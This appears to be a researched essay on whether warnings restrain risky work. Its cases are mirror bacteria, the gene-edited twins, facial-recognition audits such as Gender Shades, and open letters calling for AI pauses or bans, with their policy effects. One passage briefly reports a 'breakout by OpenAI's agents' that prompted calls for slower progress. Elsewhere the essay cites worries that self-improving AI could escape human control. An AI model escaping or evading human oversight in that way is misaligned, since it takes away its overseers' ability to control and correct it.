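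Academies have been more hesitant. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop at which participants disagreed about the danger and said that significant evidence was lacking. One thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, had earlier said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. But at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell would need to build mirror proteins, might be a red line.

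Governments have mostly studied the matter. The UK government (2025) published a note from an expert roundtable, whose participants worried that a ban on all mirror research would stop useful work on medicines and materials. In a progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), ministers named mirror biology as a longer-term risk and promised to work with experts and industry to understand it. WHO, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), referred countries to its existing guidance on risky research. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for a global forum to agree on red lines.

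The American organization NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have also jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological risks.

None of these documents binds anyone. After a meeting of scientists and policy experts, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) concluded that securing policy commitments would take more work, and proposed a code of conduct as a medium-term step. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) was still explaining the basics to officials who might come across the subject in a briefing.

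It is too early to credit the warning with preventing anything. Experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so a laboratory that renounces it today is giving up something it could not have made anyway. The harder test will come when mirror life is close to feasible and someone sees a way to profit from it. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, imagines a drug company promising to keep its mirror bacteria safely contained.

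### One scientist who went ahead

Gene editing also drew warnings, and one scientist went ahead despite them. In October 2015 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, said that doctors should not make genetic changes that a patient's descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015). The committee wanted a temporary moratorium, according to Schaeffer's *UNESCO Calls for Moratorium on Edits to the Human Genome*. That December the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use such editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

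In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in China that twin girls had been born from embryos edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of the plan but did not make it public. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practicing medicine illegally. China later amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos.

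The earlier declarations had some effect. Laboratories in many countries had the tools, yet no other team had announced such a birth. But a declaration works only on people who care what their colleagues think or expect to suffer for ignoring them. The prison sentence may do more to deter other scientists, though it came after the girls were born.

How much one defector matters depends on the hazard. Nearly universal restraint may be good enough when each violation harms a few people. But a single violation could be catastrophic if it involves a bacterium that could spread around the world, and people who fear superintelligence say much the same about AI.

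### How AI compares

The four cases differ on the conditions that make it easier for a profession to restrain itself.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Edited embryos, 2018 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could do it** | A small field of specialists | Many laboratories with access to embryos | Nobody yet | A handful of companies |
| **Who pays** | Mostly public funders | Public funders and private money | Public and charitable funders | Investors and customers |
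| **Commercial stakes** | Small at first | Modest | Small so far | Very large |
| **Do the warners control the work?** | Largely | No | Largely | Company chiefs do, most others don't |
| **Can outsiders detect it?** | Through colleagues and publications | Only if colleagues speak up | Perhaps through purchases of materials | They can see data centers but not what runs inside |

AI has few frontier developers, which makes voluntary restraint more likely to hold. Suppose each developer able to cause a disaster independently has a 99% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is about 95% if there are five, but only about 37% if there are a hundred. The number of such developers may grow if the same capabilities become cheaper to build.

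Money is the biggest difference between biology in 1974 and AI. The biologists depended on public grants, so one agency could turn their promise into a condition of employment for much of the field. No funder can impose such a condition on the AI companies. Companies also entered the biologists' field mostly after the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, less than two years after signing the letter. Berg later argued that scientists at public institutions have to settle the rules early, because once companies dominate the research it is too late.

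AI warnings used to come mainly from people who could not stop the work themselves, including most signers of the 2023 call for an AI pause. But *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026. All three run companies that build AI. Policymakers initially answered "not yet". Altman also said that safety concerns had contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing, a kind of pressure that the signers of the Berg letter never faced.

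Control over the work is less useful if stopping alone means falling behind. Berg and colleagues pledged to pause their own research in the same letter that asked everyone else to pause. They could do this because losing a few months would not ruin a university department. An AI company that slows down alone is in a worse position, like the lab in the two-lab example whose rival keeps racing.

Secrecy is also more rewarding in AI. A biologist who ran a forbidden experiment in 1974 would have gained little from it without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the violation. Even He Jiankui wanted the world to know about his experiment. An AI company can profit from a model without describing it to anyone, for example by using it to write software or speed up its own research.

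Finally, biologists could say fairly precisely what they were giving up. The Berg letter listed two types of experiment to pause, and opponents of mirror bacteria can still accept work on useful mirror molecules. AI developers cannot separate dangerous work from useful work as cleanly. The ability to find flaws in software helps a company repair its own systems and an attacker break into someone else's, so a developer that withheld that ability would often have to withhold the product too.

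## Audits of facial recognition

The best measurement of how an ethical warning changed an AI product comes from facial recognition. In 2018 two researchers named three companies whose software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on any other group. A later study checked what those companies and two competitors did next. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the 2018 researchers had no control over the work they criticized, and they wanted the software fixed rather than the work stopped.

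### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The usual collections of test faces could hide mistakes. Only 4.4% of the people in one collection, released by a US government institute, were darker-skinned women, so software could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They also divided people by gender, which gave four groups of similar size, from 21% of the faces (darker women) to 30% (lighter men).

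In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its software Face++. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of the darker women, Megvii's 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter men. This gap was hard to see in the overall error rates, which were between 6% and 12%.

The photographs were easy to classify, since most of the politicians faced the camera in decent light. Differences in image quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Portraits from some African parliaments were of lower quality than the European ones, but the South African portraits were about as sharp, and every mistake Microsoft's system made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

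### What the named companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after the private notice and the other two after about six months. The new audit also tested Amazon and a small company called Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had covered.

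| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as the named companies had 15 months earlier, which suggests that the industry as a whole was not improving as quickly as those companies.

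Nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the difference-in-differences calculation lacks one of its four numbers, their starting error rate. The average error on darker women fell from 30% to about 8%, or by 22 points, at the companies the audit named. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, averaged 27% in 2018. If they had also started at 30%, they improved by 3 points, and the audit accounts for the other 19 points of the named companies' improvement. For the audit to have made no difference, Amazon and Kairos would also have had to improve by 22 points, from a starting error of 49%, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

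This reasoning assumes that the named companies would not have improved faster anyway. They were larger than Kairos and could spend more on research, but Amazon had the same advantages as Microsoft and IBM and had not caught up. Buolamwini and Gebru had also chosen companies for their large market share and because outsiders could test their products, rather than for poor performance, so the named companies did not have unusual room to improve. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Kairos's founder responded publicly to the audit, so the company was not fully sheltered from the warning. If Kairos made some repairs as a result, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

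With only five companies, luck is hard to rule out. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates on darker-skinned women in 2018, but there would be a one in ten chance of that even if naming made no difference.

The companies could also have improved their test results without improving their products. They did not have the researchers' photographs, but *Gender Shades* explained how to assemble a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only the guesses its software was at least 99% confident about. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

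*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested several products in October 2019 and found that the companies named in earlier audits had improved at guessing gender, the task those audits had measured. The accuracy gap between groups on that task was down to 0.5 points at Amazon, which had attacked Buolamwini's methods after the 2019 study named it. The gap was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which no audit had yet named. On guessing age, however, gaps of 29 points remained at both Microsoft and Amazon.

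The objection that the companies were already improving is strongest for IBM. In its reply to *Gender Shades*, quoted by Quartz, IBM said it had been working on accuracy for the past nine months. That would mean it started in about May 2017, well before the researchers contacted it. IBM had an obvious motive to say so, but it did have a new version ready 66 days after the notice, which is quick for work started from scratch. The audit may only have sped up that work. Microsoft also said it had already taken steps, though its new version came four months after IBM's. The audit probably caused much of the improvement at the named companies, and the later change at Amazon strengthens that conclusion, but nobody can say how many percentage points of the improvement were due to the audit.

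### Better accuracy and less use

Police departments buy this software to match a face from a security camera to a name, not to guess someone's gender. Improvements in guessing gender had not solved the problem in matching faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, later tested 189 algorithms on matching pairs of faces. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

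Facial recognition's accuracy in police use also differs from its accuracy in laboratory tests. Amazon told police using its Rekognition tool to accept only matches with a confidence score of 99% or higher. But one sheriff's office that used the tool said it set no threshold, according to Biometric Update.

Even a large gain in accuracy can leave more people wrongly identified if it makes the product easier to sell. If a company cuts the rate of false matches by two-thirds and police then run five times as many searches, the number of false matches rises by two-thirds.

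Many critics would object to the technology even if it made no mistakes. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that police use is too dangerous whether or not the software is accurate. Software that recognizes everyone equally well is also better at tracking everyone. Correcting uneven accuracy can itself intrude on people's privacy, since companies need more varied faces to train on. To address the faults that *Gender Shades* had exposed, IBM assembled a new set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

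### The company halts of June 2020

For more than two years after *Gender Shades*, companies improved their products but kept them on sale. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders declined to ban sales of Rekognition to governments and police, as HuffPost reported. They knew about its errors by then, since the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had shown a year earlier that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots.

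On May 25, 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racism in policing spread across the country. On June 8 IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition business. On June 10 Amazon announced that police could not use Rekognition for a year, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on it.

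The audits alone can hardly explain why three announcements came in four days after two years without one. The protests must have determined the timing, and Amazon would probably have kept selling to police without them. But most of the protesters' demands had nothing to do with software, and the audits help to explain why technology companies responded by giving up this product in particular. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, including in a letter in which Amazon shareholders asked the company to stop selling to police. Without that work, the companies might have answered the protests with donations and statements of sympathy instead.

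The companies also lost little by halting sales. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police anyway. Police departments bought much of their software from specialized suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling it, so a department that lost Rekognition could switch to one of them. A lab that slows down alone faces the same problem, because its competitors can carry on, but the companies that halted sales had little of the market to lose.

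In 2021, Amazon extended its pause on police use without setting an end date, but the pause doesn't cover every government customer. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military unit uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to analyze them with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents don't show that Rekognition's results determined any arrest, and Amazon said it cannot see what customers do with its services.

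### Bans and penalties

Cities had begun to act before the companies did. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to bar its own agencies from using facial recognition, and HuffPost listed the misidentification of darker-skinned people among the reasons. A week later, Buolamwini testified to a congressional committee holding hearings on the technology (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). The link between the audits and a law is especially direct in Boston. On June 9, 2020, Buolamwini cited the studies of IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to the city council in support of a ban (*Oral Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2020), and the council voted for one about two weeks later. The council might have passed the ban anyway, because the protests were at their height, but by then the audits had given campaigners their best-known evidence.

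A city's ban on facial recognition often applies only to its own staff. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by asking neighboring police forces to run searches for them.

In the best-known American penalty, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 from using facial recognition for surveillance for the next five years. Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods, and employees followed or accused innocent customers. The FTC also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any software it had developed from them.

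Rite Aid had already switched off its cameras in 2020, when Reuters was about to publish an investigation. So publicity can apparently make a business stop using a technology, as well as fix its faults, at least if the business might offend its customers and can manage without the technology. The order mainly stopped the company from quietly starting again and warned other shops that they could be punished.

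The European Union went furthest. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. It also prohibits anyone from building a face database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its product. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Under certain conditions, police may still search recorded footage for a face, and many ordinary investigations use the technology this way.

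### Police use in 2025 and 2026

No agency publishes a national count of facial recognition searches by American police, but older figures give some idea of the scale. *Gender Shades* cited a 2016 estimate that police could search the faces of at least 117 million Americans. New York City's police ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, about 15 a day, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. Since 2025, federal immigration officers have also used a phone app to identify people they stop.

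False matches also continue to lead to wrongful arrests. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted more than a dozen. It filed lawsuits over two such arrests that year, in Maryland and Florida, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). The count is small compared with the number of searches, but it includes only people who found out that software had identified them.

Britain is quickly expanding police use of facial recognition. Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new rules in November, after an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans with these cameras. A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months. The government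 also credits the trial with a 10.5% fall in local crime, but it gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

The planned British law would allow live facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that breaks the rules. A public consultation found strong support for the technology and for firmer safeguards, and the government is acting on both.

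In the United States, the Ban the Scan campaign still lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as cities with bans. Other places have loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in 2020, but in 2022, when the city was worried about rising murders, it allowed police to use the technology again for violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval. A year later, the legislature approved the use of software that is at least 98% accurate in federal tests.

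New restrictions are still appearing. Milwaukee's police have stopped using facial recognition, although cases involving its past use remain in the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Erie County in New York banned businesses from using it in May 2026, after a disclosure about the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). In November 2026, the sponsors of a New Jersey bill wanted to learn how police use the technology before deciding on limits (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

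Congress has passed nothing comparable. Members first proposed a federal moratorium in 2020 and introduced it again in September 2026. According to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, the latest version would forbid federal agencies to use such systems unless Congress explicitly authorized them. States would have to pass similar bans to keep receiving certain federal grants. Microsoft's 2020 promise was meant to last until there was a national law, which Congress still has not passed.

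### Why one demand was easier to meet

The named companies could repair their software in months, apparently by training it on more varied faces. Overall errors also fell, so the companies had a better product to sell. Unlike the labs' choice in the two-lab example, each company gained from fixing the fault whether or not a rival did the same. But a company that stops selling to police can lose those customers to a rival.

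The first demand, for lower error rates, was also easier to measure. Anyone could check whether an error rate had fallen from 34.7% to 17%, and reporters could rank the companies. City councils have no similar measure of how much surveillance is too much, so campaigners who wanted less of it had to win votes, and sometimes lost them again a few years later.

Success on accuracy may even have made the second demand harder to win. Virginia's 98% rule turned the critics' complaint into a requirement that good software can meet. The Home Office describes a new police algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias", and presents independent testing as a reason for the public to trust it. People who opposed facial recognition mainly because it misidentified Black women have fewer objections to such a system. Buolamwini anticipated this in 2019, when her first point in answering Amazon's criticisms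 was that even very accurate software could be abused. An error-free system could still be used to identify everyone at a protest, and it would pass an audit of error rates.

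## Open letters calling for a pause or a ban

Buolamwini and Gebru named three companies, so a later audit could compare them with two that had not been named. People who want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems have mostly written open letters to the whole industry, so there are no unaddressed companies to use for comparison. Two American nonprofits organized the four best-known statements. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, published one in March 2023 and another in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety published the others in May 2023 and November 2026.

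### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause would have to include every important developer, and outsiders would need to be able to verify it. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would affect only a very small pool of models and leave other AI research alone.

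"Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Fortune (2023) reported on March 29 that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. No lab announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training a model called Gemini. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the largest version took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and xAI released its first model that November.

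OpenAI may have complied with the letter by coincidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. He also criticized the letter for having too little technical detail, and he did not promise to wait six months. If OpenAI had no plans to start training anyway, the gap before its next big model can't be credited to the letter.

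For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails, mostly to early signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause, asking why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

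Most of them did not foresee an apocalypse either, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some thought AI companies were doing bad engineering. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, asked what would happen if railway engineers decided to "move fast and break things".

Their hopes for the letter varied too. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science, thought it would give companies some cover for being cautious. Winfield wanted regulators to act, because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take AI's risks more seriously.

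The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec, who were MIT students, contacted extra signers at MIT because they expected them to reply. They held most of the interviews in late April and early May, when it was clear that no lab was pausing, so some signers may have misremembered how hopeful they had been in March. Hindsight is less likely to explain why they disagreed with so much of the text.

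These disagreements weakened the letter as a signal, despite its many signatures. A public list of names can create common knowledge that thousands of experts want a halt. But an executive who suspected that many of them did not really want this particular halt had less reason to expect a rival to take the letter seriously.

### From extinction to Anthropic

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It asked for so little that almost anyone with the same worry could agree. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. According to its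 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

The sentence, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), achieved that aim, since critics could no longer dismiss fear of extinction as something only outsiders felt. But it contained no deadline and no limit on training, so the three company heads could keep building AI without breaking any promise.

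In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* again made a demand: a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signers. The statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter. This time the heads of the frontier developers did not sign.

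Even prominent supporters described the request differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated development. Tegmark's conclusion that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence goes too far, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop it first.

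No frontier developer gave up the goal of building superintelligence, but in September 2026 two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed to forbid it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and require developers to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The ban would be permanent, whereas the 2025 statement called for one that could be lifted.

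It is hard to say how much the statement influenced the bill, because Sanders and Casar had by then heard many warnings besides the institute's. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. He also reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed it and that Amodei, Altman and Musk were at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for more oversight.

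The most recent of the four statements, *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 18, 2026, is about one company. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself after warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

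The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that Tegmark signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views would be unlikely to agree on a policy, even if they could agree on an accusation, and the statement makes no specific request of Anthropic.

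Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AISN #86* (2026). It had only a day to affect the sale, and nobody knows how high the price would have gone without it. Anthropic's prospectus had also already warned investors about existential risks, so they had less to learn from the statement than other readers did.

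### Did development slow down?

Without a comparison group, the best available test is whether AI progress departed from its earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a six-month halt would make the largest runs about half as large as expected. Epoch's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and companies release their largest models at irregular intervals. One short pause might therefore not be visible in the data, though a lasting slowdown would be.

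Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year. This rate is slightly below the earlier trend, but both estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. Companies were also using their chips for other purposes, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

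Capability is a better measure than the size of training runs, because a company can make a model more capable without a larger run. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year over the next year and a half. In September 2026, Epoch still measured a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

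According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's scale, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, which puts the recent pace at about 19 points a year.

At the pace of early 2023, a six-month delay would have left the index about 4 points lower. No such shortfall stands out, and the one clear break in the trend is an acceleration. The index doesn't rule out that the letters kept progress from accelerating even more. But to support that claim, someone would have to name a model that a developer canceled or postponed because of a letter, and none has come to light.

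### London, Washington and Manchester

Politicians took more notice than developers did, but politicians were also hearing similar warnings from the companies. On March 29, 2023, as newspapers reported on the pause letter, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law. On May 24, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed.

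The extinction statement came out six days later. Sunak answered that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and on June 7 he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on October 26, a week before the summit opened, he quoted the statement's one sentence.

Sunak had already discussed the danger with the company heads before the statement appeared, but he used the statement in public to explain why the world needed a summit. It probably also made a summit easier to justify to people who knew his white paper. The statement made a real contribution, though part of the credit belongs to the three executives, who had warned him in person and then signed it.

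At Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China signed the declaration, but it was not binding. Britain also created an AI Safety Institute, whose staff test new models with the companies' cooperation. Sunak's successors kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute, but the diplomatic agreement weakened. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration.

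President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used a 1950 defense law to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. This threshold was almost five times the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4, and companies could exceed it as long as they reported doing so.

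The letters had less to do with this order than with the British summit. Long sections of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which White House staff had covered in a blueprint published about two months before ChatGPT came out. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The reporting rule resembles something the pause letter's signers had asked for, but other experts had also proposed tracking large training runs.

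Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Other requests in the March 2023 letter fared little better.

| What the signers asked governments for | Closest government action | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on training beyond GPT-4, if the labs did not pause | None | Nothing to enforce |
| Tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters | Biden's 2023 executive order | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
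| New authorities dedicated to AI | Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | It still tests models but cannot block a release |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | A European directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |

A politician can also accept a warning without wanting a binding rule. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction sentence in a speech. As Kayser-Bril points out, a few seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

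World leaders took up the subject again at the United Nations in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek the agreement. Countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

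Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a danger *The MisAnthropic Statement* had raised twelve days earlier. Its signers can't take much credit for his warning, because company heads had been asking for slower progress since September, after a breakout by OpenAI's agents, and governments usually take longer than twelve days to plan a diplomatic campaign. The compact is also still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

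### Could the warnings have made things worse?

Kayser-Bril thinks the companies gained from these warnings. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 von der Leyen was talking about extinction. In his view, executives diverted politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, which threatened their profits, to distant dangers that only they could claim to manage. He compares this to Musk promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a planned high-speed railway in California.

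Musk is the best example of a self-interested signer, since he asked for a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4 while starting a company that needed time to catch up with it. But most of the pause letter's signers had no AI company to protect. If the executives meant to save themselves from the EU's AI Act, they failed. The EU adopted it in 2024 with extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. Kayser-Bril also concedes that the letters had a large effect on what politicians discussed, a larger effect than many of the signers would claim.

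A simpler version of the complaint is that warnings serve as advertising, because software capable of ending the world must be very good. This was more plausible in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse and few people could check how good it was. Today customers can try a model before paying for it. AsiaOne's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the company filed for its share sale while its chief was warning of an existential threat. This is weak evidence for the advertising theory, because securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, so the prospectus would have needed a warning whether or not it helped sales.

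Other critics fear that frightened legislators will let the largest companies write the rules. Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, later accused big companies of stoking fear of extinction to burden competitors that give their models away. Licensing can burden smaller competitors more, as Ng suggests. If a license costs $5 million in tests and paperwork, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

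Legislators can avoid this by exempting smaller models, as Biden did with his threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only the richest companies could expect to cross. The companies also haven't consistently asked for strict rules. OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Anthropic's critics accuse it of lobbying for self-serving regulation and also, according to Constantin, of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Both charges can be true, because a company can support the rules that suit it and fight the others. These charges are a good reason to watch who drafts a law, but they don't justify keeping quiet about a danger.

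The hardest objection to answer is that early warnings led some of their readers to build AI themselves. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent AI might escape human control. Musk recommended it and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended it on his blog in early 2015. In an email that May, later made public in their lawsuit, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In December they announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.

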